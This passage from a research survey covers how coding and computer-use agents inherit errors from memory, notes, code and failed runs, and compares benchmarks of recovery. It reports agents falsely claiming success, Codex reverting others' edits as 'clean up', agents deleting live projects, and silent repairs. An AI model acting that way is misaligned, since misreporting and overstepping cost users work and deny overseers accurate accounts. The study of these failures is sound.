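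Wang and colleagues also traced which stored rules had been in the prompt during the runs that produced new rules. They counted a rule as suspect if agents succeeded less often on the tasks where they retrieved it. In most settings, new rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves. It is plausible that errors in old rules cause errors in new ones, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the tasks where agents retrieved suspect rules may have been harder.

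Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked the rules, the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks. But when the researchers gave the approved rules to the agent that wrote its own guidance for each task, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Notes that load at every start

A note that the harness loads at the start of every session can affect all later work, including work to which the note is irrelevant. Takase's *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) comes from a small Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen agents, each with its own job. Each agent starts a session by reading a file about its earlier sessions and ends by adding to that file. In nine of the jobs, these files had grown to between 9 and 122 kilobytes.

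According to Takase, agents imitate what they read, so a long diary leads to another long entry. Written instructions to keep entries short had no effect. The business then replaced one diary with a short stub, but in that same session the agent still answered three times with an outdated line from the old file. Each time, it corrected the mistake by checking the actual source.

Another agent's status file had become a log of its own mistakes from about twenty sessions. The agent seemed hesitant and defensive, and Takase suspects this came from reading the log at the start of every session. No controlled comparison tested this, however, and a file's size shows only how much old text an agent reads, not how much harm that text does.

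Clearing one file didn't solve the problem. One agent had a clean 2-kilobyte diary, but its status file had grown to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions. Clearing files can also delete lessons that are still useful, so the business now moves those lessons elsewhere first. That step also needed supervision. In one case, 14 lessons piled up in a temporary list because no session had moved them to their permanent place.

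An agent usually writes its closing note when its context is nearly full, which may make the note worse. But it also knows more about the session then than any later reader will. Takase therefore lets the agent write the note at the end of a session and leaves pruning until the start of the next, when the context is fresh.

Adding a correction to memory may not be enough if the old claim stays there. Takase cites MemConflict, a 2026 benchmark on which none of six memory systems scored above 0.25 at recognising that two stored claims conflicted.

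### Extending the agent's own code

Code carries errors forward even if the agent keeps no notes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs from scratch and then extend them in several stages. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The benchmark has 36 programs with 196 stages in total.

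No model got every stage of any program right. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all tests in 14.8% of stages. Across models, the share of solutions that passed the tests of a stage's main features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last.

The researchers also measured erosion, which is high when a few complicated functions contain most of a program's logic. They first give each function f a weight:

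mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with 100 lines and a CC of 20 has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions, each with 9 lines and a CC of 3, their combined mass is 90, and erosion is 200/290, or 69%.

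Erosion increased over the stages in 77% of runs. It averaged 0.68 for the agents' programs and 0.34 for 473 open-source projects. The agents' code also contained more duplicated and wasteful lines. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs. However, this compares whole stages of new programs with single commits to existing projects, and a commit may be much smaller than a stage.

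Instructing GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. It also reduced the share of stages that passed all tests from 14.8% to 9.2%. With such instructions, most models started with cleaner code, but the code still got worse from stage to stage.

SlopCodeBench can't show how much of the drop in success rate comes from inherited flaws, because the later stages may be harder in themselves. Separating the two causes requires giving an agent the same later task with clean starting code.

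### The same task from clean and inherited code

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two conditions in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark also known as EvoClaw, using 98 development steps from seven open-source projects. In one, the agent started each step from the developers' own code. In the other, it continued from the code it had built so far.

The score combines the share of required new tests that pass (recall, R) with a measure of how little the agent broke (precision, P):

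P = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Score = 2PR / (P + R)

If a step requires 17 new tests to pass, and the agent gets all 17 to pass but breaks 51 others, recall is 100%, precision is 26% (18/69), and the score is 41%.

Leading models scored over 80% when they started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they continued from their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the machine-learning library scikit-learn fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding working features, but the tests they had broken accumulated.

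The steps are the same in both conditions, so their difficulty doesn't explain the gap. But bad code may not explain all of it, because agents in the continuous runs also had a longer history to work with, which harnesses such as Claude Code compacted during the run. The models date from early 2026 or before.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started every task in a fresh session to remove the effect of earlier conversation. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing their own. Five coding systems, each tested with both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

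Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points for the second change and 7.2 for the third. On the first change, where both versions started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the later gaps.

The next table uses a stricter measure, the percentage of attempts in which the new task's tests and all tests from earlier tasks passed.

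| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 |

When the agent's earlier code passed its tests, the agent did about as well building on that code as on the developers' code. Nearly all the drop in performance came from building on code that already failed a test. The researchers hid the tests from the agents, so this result doesn't show that agents ignored known failures.

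In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous task, so the next run started from code that lacked a feature rather than from faulty code. In another 26%, tests failed because names were missing or didn't match, which may only mean that the agent had chosen different names from the developers. When the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, agents still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

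In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent copied the faulty splitting and failed again when it worked from its own earlier code, but it succeeded when it worked from the developers' code. It had in effect followed a bad example, as in the memory experiments, although nobody had stored the code as an example.

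Pan and colleagues conclude that failing tests matter more than untidy code. That fits their data, but they tested at most two inherited changes, and the developers' versions of these changes had a median of only 17 lines. Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion that built up over as many as eight stages of whole programs, and erosion on that scale could still slow later work.

### Locks that agents forget to release

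When several agents work on one project, they can also inherit mistakes from each other. In January 2026, Cursor published an account of its work with large numbers of autonomous coding agents (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Cursor first gave all agents equal rank and had them coordinate through one shared file. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock kept two agents from claiming the same task.

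According to Cursor, agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. A forgotten lock has much the same effect as a false "done" mark, because other agents leave the claimed task alone. This is a developer's report without a controlled comparison, so it shows only that the problem occurs.

The harness can release an agent's locks when its run ends, so the agent doesn't have to remember to do it. In case the harness crashes, each lock can also expire after, say, ten minutes unless the agent renews it. But an agent that spends fifteen minutes on a slow test could lose its lock and then write to files that another agent has started to edit. The harness should therefore check that the agent still holds the lock before accepting a change.

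A wrong plan can spread in the same way as a wrong status. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes how a slightly wrong assumption early on can grow into an entirely wrong solution. Cursor's long-running agents therefore propose a plan before they start. This delays the work but gives a person the chance to correct the assumption. Reviewing the plan can't catch mistakes that the agent makes later.

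### Notes that a later run can check

A note is easier to trust if it includes the evidence for it. For example, an agent could write "The test server used port 3001 on 4 December, according to `lsof -i :3001`" instead of "The test server uses port 3001", so that a later agent can run the command again. The evidence takes up a little space, and checking it takes an extra command whenever an agent relies on the note. Some notes can't be checked with a command, such as one saying that a user prefers short commit messages.

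A language model can review notes that have no such test, but the AgentDriver results show that using a weak reviewer may be worse than adding nothing.

Expiry dates help with facts that were once true. Ding and colleagues point out that without them, nothing marks an old memory as out of date. A port number might expire after a week, while the project's programming language might need no date. Any date is a guess, so the agent may repeat checks needlessly or act on a stale note. An expired note may still be right, so the agent should check it again instead of deleting it.

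Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving saved state than on governing or repairing it.

### A test before the first change

In a progress file, such as a task list kept on disk, each entry is only a claim by an earlier run. A new run can check those claims before it adds anything:

1. Read the progress file and the recent Git history, and look for changes that nobody has committed.
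2. Run the tests from all earlier tasks and save the results.
3. If a finished feature fails its test, correct the progress file and deal with the failure before building on that feature.
4. Make the new change, run the same tests again and compare the results.

Running the tests before changing anything gives the agent a baseline. A failure at this point comes from an earlier run or from the environment, such as a service that is down. If a test fails only after the agent's change, that change is the likely cause. Without a baseline, the agent may search its own change for a fault that was already there, or dismiss a new fault as an old one.

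The main drawback of running the tests at the start and end of every run is the added time, which is twenty minutes if the tests take ten. An agent can instead start with a few quick tests of the main features and run the full set only before it finishes, but then it finds some failures left by earlier runs late. Tests that fail at random also lead agents to search for faults that don't exist.

Pan and colleagues recommend running earlier tests after every change. Their results suggest this would help, but they didn't try it, since their agents couldn't see the tests. In Deng and colleagues' study, the agents with the worst results edited the same files repeatedly and seldom ran tests. But Gemini 3.1 Pro tested very often and still scored well below the best models.

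A clean baseline also covers only what the tests check. In another of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers had fixed the problem throughout the file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next, but failed at the third, when code from the project's later history relied on the developers' wider fix.

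## Whether to repair, ask or stop, and what to report

After an agent finds residue and checks the residue's current state, it has to decide whether to repair it, ask or stop. The choice depends mainly on whether the agent created the residue itself and whether it could undo a mistaken repair.

| | The agent can undo the repair | The agent can't undo the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made the state | Repair it and report it | Prepare the repair and ask |
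| Someone else made the state | Leave it, work around it and mention it | Leave it, and ask if it blocks the task |

### An example of each case

Suppose an agent preparing a new version of a shop's website changed the port in a settings file from 3000 to 3001 during testing and forgot to change it back. The edit is recorded in its log and is easy to reverse, so the agent should restore that one line, run the tests and mention the mistake in its report. Restoring the whole file from Git would be riskier, because it could erase a colleague's later edits to other lines.

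The agent has also emailed 300 customers a discount code that doesn't work. It caused this problem too, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the remedy. A correction email can't be unsent, and the shop may prefer to make the code valid. The agent should draft the correction, hold back any further emails of its own that contain the code, and ask the shop which remedy it wants.

Suppose the agent finds an uncommitted edit that it didn't make and that turns off a payment test. It could make the repair reversible by saving a copy of the file before turning the test back on. But whoever made the edit may still be working and would return to a file that behaves differently. The agent can instead do its own work in a separate copy of the project and mention the edit.

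A database called `shop_old` takes up most of the server's disk, and the agent didn't create it. Deleting it would destroy data the agent knows nothing about. If the task fits in the remaining space, the agent should leave the database alone. If not, it should ask.

Suppose an agent finds a two-gigabyte folder called `export_tmp`, created during the hour when it was working, and can't tell whether it made the folder. The harness has since compacted the conversation, and neither the summary nor the log mentions the folder. The agent should treat it as someone else's, because keeping it unnecessarily wastes some disk space, whereas deleting a colleague's export could lose them a day's work. Likewise, an agent that doesn't know whether it can undo a repair should assume that it can't.

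Agents can often replace an irreversible repair with a reversible one. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any it shouldn't have removed. Similarly, an agent can rename a folder instead of deleting it, although a program that looks for the old name will then fail.

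A reversible repair can also become irreversible while it is in place. An agent can change a price back in the database at any time, but it can't undo the orders customers placed in the meantime.

### What counts as damage

Telling an agent to "leave everything as you found it" so that it cleans up after itself can go wrong. Research on reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour, shows why.

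A robot that earns points only for its task has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. Its designer can subtract a penalty for side effects at every step:

reward = task points − β × d(current state, baseline)

Here d measures how much the current state differs from a baseline, and β sets how much that difference matters. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) compared several baselines. The choice of baseline determines whether the robot has any reason to repair what it broke.

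Suppose a room contains a vase and a newspaper at 9:00. At 9:05 the robot knocks the vase over, and it breaks into two pieces that the robot could glue together. At 9:10 a resident throws the newspaper away. The table shows the robot's penalty at 9:15 if d counts the objects that differ from the baseline and β is 1.

| What the robot does after 9:10 | Baseline: the room at 9:00 | Baseline: the robot does nothing from now on | Baseline: the robot has done nothing since 9:00 |
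|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Glues the vase | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Glues the vase and puts the newspaper back | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the penalty is measured against the room as it was at 9:00, gluing the vase lowers it. But the penalty also counts the resident's change, so the robot does best if it also takes the newspaper out of the bin. It would do equally well to stop the resident from throwing the newspaper away.

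If the baseline is doing nothing from now on, the robot gets a penalty when it breaks the vase. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the robot has no reason to mend it. With this crude way of counting, it would even lose a point for the repair, because the repair changes something.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a better measure of difference, called relative reachability:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

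The sum covers all N possible states s, and R(x, s) measures from 0 to 1 how easily the agent can get from x to s. The penalty counts only lost options, and gluing the vase removes none, so the repair is no longer penalized. But doing nothing also has zero penalty, so the robot still has no reason to mend the vase.

The last column gives the sensible answer here, which is to glue the vase and leave the newspaper in the bin. Its baseline can fail in other cases. Suppose a robot earns points for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, the robot can collect its points and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This baseline also requires predicting what would have happened without the robot.

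Language models that follow written instructions don't calculate such a penalty, but instructions can imply a baseline. An agent that takes "leave everything as you found it" literally may undo a colleague's work. An agent told to "change nothing that the task doesn't require" has a reason to leave its own earlier mess in place. The instruction "undo your own temporary changes and leave everyone else's alone" avoids both problems, as long as the agent has a reliable log of what it changed.

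### What developers ask of their models

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, an agent should consider a backup or a dry run. It should also document what it did and how to reverse it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the Spec's principles for agents to 12 September 2025. The notes for later versions, up to 18 August 2026, announce no change to these principles, though they mention small edits.

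The agent must also stay within the scope agreed with the user, even if going further seems likely to help the user. That rules out deleting `shop_old` as a favour. The section on side effects has no separate rule for damage the agent has already done, so it leaves open whether cleaning up is automatically within scope.

OpenAI's instructions for Codex deal more directly with unexpected changes in a project. Over time, they have given the agent fewer reasons to ask about changes it didn't make:

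- OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to a model released in February 2026, contains a prompt with the rule "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed".
- A version in use by March 2026 tells the agent to ask only if the changes directly conflict with its task. It appears in *使用 mitmproxy 抓取 codex 数据包*, a Chinese blog post about capturing the data that Codex sends.
- In what appears to be a later version, the agent asks only if the changes make the task impossible. This wording comes from *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous and undated comparison of two Codex prompts.

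All three versions forbid the agent from reverting changes it didn't make unless the user asks. The early prompt also told the agent to prefer action and not to end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked", which fits poorly with stopping at every unexpected edit. Such edits are common when people and several agents share a folder, which may be why OpenAI relaxed the rule.

Users have reported the mistake that the ban on reverting is meant to prevent. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user describes how, after someone else had changed files, Codex restored them to the previous commit as "clean up". In *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a user of GPT-5.2 in Cursor reports that the agent mistook manual edits for unintended changes and tried to undo them. These two reports don't show how often this happens or whether the newer prompts reduced it.

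The rule works only if the agent knows which changes are its own. The later Codex prompt tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions about anything missing from a compacted summary. If the summary omits one of the agent's edits, the agent will probably attribute it to the user and leave it alone. This is safer than mistaking a user's edit for its own, but the agent's mistake may then stay in the project.

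The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, suggests a prompt that puts more weight on whether an action is reversible. Under this prompt, the agent should make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and continue. It should stop for a significant change in scope, a decision that only the user can make, a real obstacle, or an irreversible or destructive action. For the faulty discount code, the agent can write the correction but should stop before sending it.

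Codex's "Execute" mode doesn't allow the agent to ask questions. According to *Collaboration Style*, a file in a copy of OpenAI's code from April 2026, the agent makes a sensible assumption when information is missing and states it in the final message. If the agent finds residue it can't safely repair, the cautious choice is to leave it and say so.

Anthropic treats mistakes more as a matter of character. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Askell and Carlsmith list honesty and support for human oversight among Claude's main priorities and ask it to take ownership of its mistakes. This supports disclosing mistakes, but an agent can't infer from it alone whether to delete a particular folder.

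Public scores give little evidence of whether models follow these rules when they act. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering the Model Spec's rules for text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so its lead over the newer model may partly reflect a preference for its own style. The conversations don't cover agents' actions, which OpenAI tests internally by other means.

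### Whether agents report their own errors

A report can be wrong because the agent didn't notice its error or because it noticed and didn't mention it. Most of the available evidence doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

In one small test, a developer had Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempt four browser tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in all. After each run, a program checked the actual page against a condition the agent had never seen. The agents failed but reported success in 91 runs, reached the step limit without a conclusion in another five, and never reported that they had failed.

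Both models always completed a simple login, but they falsely reported success in 39 of 40 runs on a page with changing controls. On a deletion task, Mistral Small falsely reported success in 12 of 20 runs and gpt-oss-120b in two.

In 34 of 89 runs of the login task, an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, logged in and then logged itself out. It saw the "Logout" link, correctly took it as proof that the login had worked, then clicked it and reported success. When the developer added three other links above "Logout", this didn't happen in any of 26 runs. The agent probably still clicked an unnecessary link after logging in, but one that did no harm.

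Agents could report a failure when it was obvious. When the developer ended the session halfway through the login, Mistral Small reported it in 18 of 20 runs. The agents that reported nothing in the other runs may therefore not have detected a problem. One person designed, ran and checked the test, the models were not among the strongest of 2026, and 20 runs are too few to establish a precise rate for any task.

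The larger studies have the same limitation. In Li's tests of network faults, agents usually reported success after producing a duplicate, but some of those duplicates came without any error message. Agents sometimes admit damage unprompted, as one did after deleting a live project through Windows junctions.

A test of whether agents disclose their errors would need to establish that the agent knew about the error. For example, researchers could let an agent damage a file, show it the difference between the old and new versions, and let it finish the task. If the agent's final report left out the damage, lack of information would not explain the omission. Researchers could also compare runs where the agent had repaired the file with runs where it had not, to see whether agents hide errors they have fixed.

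Until such results exist, users have little reason to take an agent's report of success as evidence that nothing went wrong. A harness can add its own evidence to the report, such as a list of changed files or the result of a check that the agent didn't write.

### Asking too often and repairing in silence

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. These aims conflict whenever an agent has to choose between asking a question and making a repair.

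If an agent working overnight asks at 8 p.m. whether it may delete a temporary folder, and the user doesn't read the question until 8 a.m., the work stops for 12 hours. Frequent questions can also make each answer less useful. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. The Antigravity user who lost the contents of a C: drive described approving actions in this way.

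It helps to look for an option other than deleting the folder or waiting. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that there is a 1% chance the folder contains 40 hours of a colleague's work. Deleting it would lose an average of 0.4 hours of work, much less than a 12-hour delay. But the two figures are comparable only if an hour of an agent's idle time matters as much as an hour of a person's lost work, and the colleague never agreed to the risk. If the agent renames the folder instead, the colleague might need ten minutes to find it again, which at a 1% chance is an average loss of six seconds. The agent can continue at once and ask about deletion in its report.

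An agent doesn't always have to stop work while it waits for an answer. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could ask about `export_tmp` at 8 p.m., write its own files elsewhere and finish the website overnight. This helps less when nearly all the remaining work depends on the answer, such as when a half-applied migration blocks the database.

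Repairing mistakes without telling the user saves them time but can hide damage that the repair didn't fix. Suppose an agent accidentally overwrites 40 prices in the live shop at 14:05 and restores them from a backup at 14:20. The price list looks right again, but six customers ordered in between. If the agent doesn't mention its mistake, nobody will know to check those orders.

The repair also removes evidence. Once the agent has restored the prices, the table no longer shows which ones were wrong, and a person looking into a customer's complaint may suspect the payment system. The agent should save a copy of the damaged table before repairing it. It should also keep the logs, error messages and the script that caused the damage, which agents may otherwise delete as leftovers.

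In this case the agent had good reason to act before asking. It had caused the damage, it could reverse the restoration with the saved copy, and each minute of waiting risked another wrong order. If a faulty process of its own is still doing harm, stopping that process usually can't wait for permission either. Its report might read:

> At 14:05 I overwrote 40 product prices by mistake. I restored them at 14:20 from the 13:00 backup. Six orders placed in between may have wrong prices, and I haven't changed them. Any price changes made between 13:00 and 14:05 may be missing. I saved the damaged table in `prices_1420.sql`.

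From this, the shop knows it still has to check six orders and ask whether anyone changed a price after 13:00. If the agent had written only "I fixed a pricing issue", that would be true, but nobody would have a reason to check.

A mistake belongs in the report if it lost information, if part of it remains uncorrected, or if another person or program may have relied on the wrong state. If the agent misspells a variable and corrects it a minute later, before anything has used the code, the user gains nothing from hearing about it.

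The agent should also admit the error in its final message, not just in a progress update. OpenAI notes that the user's screen collapses earlier updates when the final answer appears, so a user who reads only that answer would miss an admission made earlier.

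## Measuring and training recovery from an agent's own failures

Most agent benchmarks start every task in a clean environment, so their scores are little evidence of how an agent copes with the effects of its own earlier errors. Recovery-Bench, which the software company Letta published in August 2025, was an early attempt to measure this. Its agents start from the files and histories that failed runs left.

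### Starting from a weaker model's failures

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test of how well models recover from another model's failures. A weak model, gpt-4o-mini, first attempted command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Letta kept only the failed runs and had five stronger models continue from them. On average, these models solved 11.2% of the recovery tasks, compared with 26.3% in the original Terminal-Bench setting.

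The models also ranked differently in recovery than on the original tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best original score, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery, although it had solved only 20.2% of the original tasks.

Letta then varied what the models received from the failed run. They did worse than in the original setting when they got only its files, worse again with a summary of its actions, and worst with its full history. But when KC and Budathoki interrupted coding agents and handed over the work, the successors did better with a log or notes. One likely reason is that these logs came from unfinished runs, many of which may have been going well, whereas every history in Recovery-Bench comes from a weak model that failed.

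The drop from 26.3% to 11.2% probably overstates the harm done by the leftovers. Letta doesn't limit the 26.3% to the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed, which are harder on average. Suppose gpt-4o-mini solved 10 of 100 tasks, and another model solved those 10 and 16 more. The second model would score 26% on all the tasks but only 18% on the 90 that gpt-4o-mini failed, even in a clean environment. The comparison between files, summary and history doesn't have this problem, as long as all three used the same failed runs.

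### Separating harder tasks from inherited errors

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, provide the missing comparison for agents that operate a phone. They had people review six models' runs on 116 tasks step by step. They then selected 80 tasks, each with one run that contained an error, and let other agents continue from just after the first error. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

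| Model | All 116 tasks, clean start | Selected 80, clean start | Selected 80, after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 61.2 | 46.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.3 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.5 | 42.5 |

For GUI-Owl-7B, about half of the 31-point gap between the first and last columns comes from the choice of tasks. Without the middle column, the whole gap would appear to come from the error.

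Some models did as well after the error as from a clean start, but they also inherited the correct work that came before it, which could have offset any harm from the error. In a second set of 312 cases, a language model located the first error, so that starting just before it could be compared with starting just after it. GUI-Owl-7B fell from 40.4% to 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 62.2% to 58.3%, while Gemini Flash 3.8 rose from 58.3% to 61.5%. A single inherited error on a phone therefore did little or no harm to the two Gemini models' performance.

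The harness made a large difference too. Gemini Flash 3.0 solved 27.5% of the 80 tasks after the error with a plain prompt and 67.5% in a harness called MobileRun. But its clean-start score on the same tasks rose almost as much, from 40.0% to 78.8%, so MobileRun seems to improve the agent's performance in general rather than its recovery specifically.

### Tracing a failure to its first mistake

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark from agents' own failures in long desktop tasks. It simulates an office manager's computer, with 17 applications for things like email, shopping and tax returns.

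To find where a run went wrong, the researchers needed the correct value at every step. They turned each task into a graph of small operations, such as looking up a record, adding amounts or placing an order, and ran the graph on a fresh copy of the computer. They call the resulting record of correct intermediate values the gold lineage.

They then joined tasks by using the result of one as an input to another. A number that the original instruction stated now has to come from the agent's earlier work, so a mistake can spread to later tasks. The typical workflow combines three tasks and has 22 operations.

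In one workflow, EvoCUA-32B had to order trophies for an award ceremony. A document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine. It then placed the order correctly except that it entered nine as the quantity. The gold lineage contains ten at each of these points, so comparing the two shows that the error began with the miscount.

Six agents produced 619 failed runs on the 100 test tasks. For each run, the researchers identified the root cause, defined as the earliest uncorrected action without which the task would still have been solvable, and people checked the result. The researchers also repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each case contains exactly one mistake.

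They then replayed each run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, a distance called the takeover depth. At depth 0, the agent takes over immediately after the mistake, and at greater depths it inherits more work built on that mistake. Some runs are too short for the greater depths, so the benchmark's 2,250 states include 602 at depth 0 but only 231 at depth 25.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) earlier used the same idea with depths of up to five steps. The success rate of Qwen3-VL-Plus fell from 55.1% immediately after the error to 33.5% five steps later.

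### How often agents noticed and recovered

In the main test, each agent takes over its own failures. It receives the task and the earlier history as if nothing were wrong, sees the 20 most recent screenshots, and can take up to 100 more steps. Hu and colleagues report three measures:

- The Error-Awareness Rate is the share of cases in which the agent's reasoning after the takeover mentions a problem with the earlier work. A language model makes this judgement.
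- The rubric score measures partial completion of the task.
- Pass@3 is the share of cases in which at least one of three runs meets every requirement.

The table gives the first and last of these as percentages at each of the six depths. The clean-start scores come from the original, separate tasks.

| Agent | Clean start, Pass@3 | Test states | Error awareness | Pass@3 after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
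| GPT-5.5 | 85.0 | 69 | 16.2–32.3 | 18.9–25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9 | 139 | 18.8–44.0 | 0.0–7.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9 | 175 | 7.8–18.5 | 7.4–23.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1 | 613 | 21.8–32.7 | 2.3–6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2 | 571 | 14.3–25.8 | 0.0–1.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1 | 683 | 14.1–26.1 | 0.0–0.9 |

Agents noticed the problem in at most 44.0% of runs and recovered completely in at most 25.5%. Averaged over the six agents, runs that mentioned a problem succeeded only slightly more often than those that didn't (15.6% compared with 12.2%). According to Hu and colleagues, agents that recognised an error often left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the error's consequences.

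Errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix, so the 3.4-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of noticing alone.

The median delay between an error's root cause and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In 60% of the cases with a clear sign, it appeared only at the last step of the run.

### Doubts about these scores

Hu and colleagues conclude that success from a clean start doesn't imply reliable recovery, but their comparison can't establish this. The clean-start tasks take a capable agent 20 to 45 steps, while the combined workflows take 85 to 150. Each agent also takes over only workflows it has already failed, so the strongest agents face workflows that were too hard even for them. A fair comparison would include new attempts at the same workflows from a clean start.

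The awareness figures also require caution because the judge reads only the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover. It counts an agent as unaware even if the agent discovers the error ten steps later or corrects it without comment. Some agents must have done one of these, or got around the error by chance, since 12.2% of the runs labeled unaware succeeded.

The benchmark also leaves out takeover points that come after the error has become obvious. In most cases, the agent therefore had no clear sign of the error and would have had to recheck earlier work unprompted. A low score shows that agents seldom do this, but not that they ignore visible warnings.

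The success rates are also inconsistent. Pass@3 counts a case as solved if any of three runs succeeds, so it can't be lower than the success rate of single runs on the same cases. But one of the six agents succeeded in more than 31% of single runs, both when it had noticed the error and when it hadn't, while no agent's Pass@3 is above 25.5% at any depth. The researchers may have used a more lenient check for single runs, or Pass@3 may count only cases in which all three runs succeeded, as one passage in the paper implies. The 25.5% maximum is therefore uncertain.

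The figures for the best models rest on few cases. GPT-5.5 has 69 states over six depths, or about a dozen per depth. Only errors that develop slowly qualify at the greater depths, so a change between depths 20 and 25 may come from the different mix of failures rather than the extra five steps.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer, stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on controlling robot arms in 12 benchmarks. The model recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions by the end of the episode. GPT-6 Astra also graded the actions, but its judgements agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400. The result may not carry over to errors such as a wrong number in a spreadsheet, because when a robot misses an object, the camera shows that its gripper is empty.

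### Errors that agents fix by themselves

A benchmark built from failed runs leaves out most errors that agents repair on their own. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead looked for every error in 1,259 recorded runs, successful or not. Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 55% in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks.

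These runs came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are older than the best ones in CUA-Recovery. The rate is probably higher because the count includes small slips, such as typing into the wrong field, that the agent fixed by trying again. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the reviewers found no point at which the agent recognised the error. Agents can evidently recover without saying that anything was wrong, which is another reason not to measure recovery by their stated awareness.

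Duan and colleagues conclude that outside help should go first to errors the agent is unlikely to fix. Interrupting the agent at every error would waste effort and might disturb it when it was about to correct itself. But waiting is safe only if the agent can't do permanent damage in its next few steps. For example, an agent that has just emailed the wrong customers may keep emailing others on the list.

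### Help with finding and fixing the error

If noticing an error were the main obstacle, telling the agent about it would solve most of the problem. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested this with 129 errors from runs by ten open models in customer service, in tasks with changing requests, and in AppWorld's simulated apps. Up to 12 models continued from each error under four conditions:

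1. no help
2. a notice that an earlier action was wrong
3. the location of that action
4. guidance on how to repair it

The best model completed only 16% of its recoveries without help and 27% with repair guidance. These percentages include errors that may be impossible to fix. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues found a working repair for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 could not be corrected with the available tools, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed. GPT-6.1 Sol, when given guidance, completed 13 recoveries on 18 customer-service errors with a known repair.

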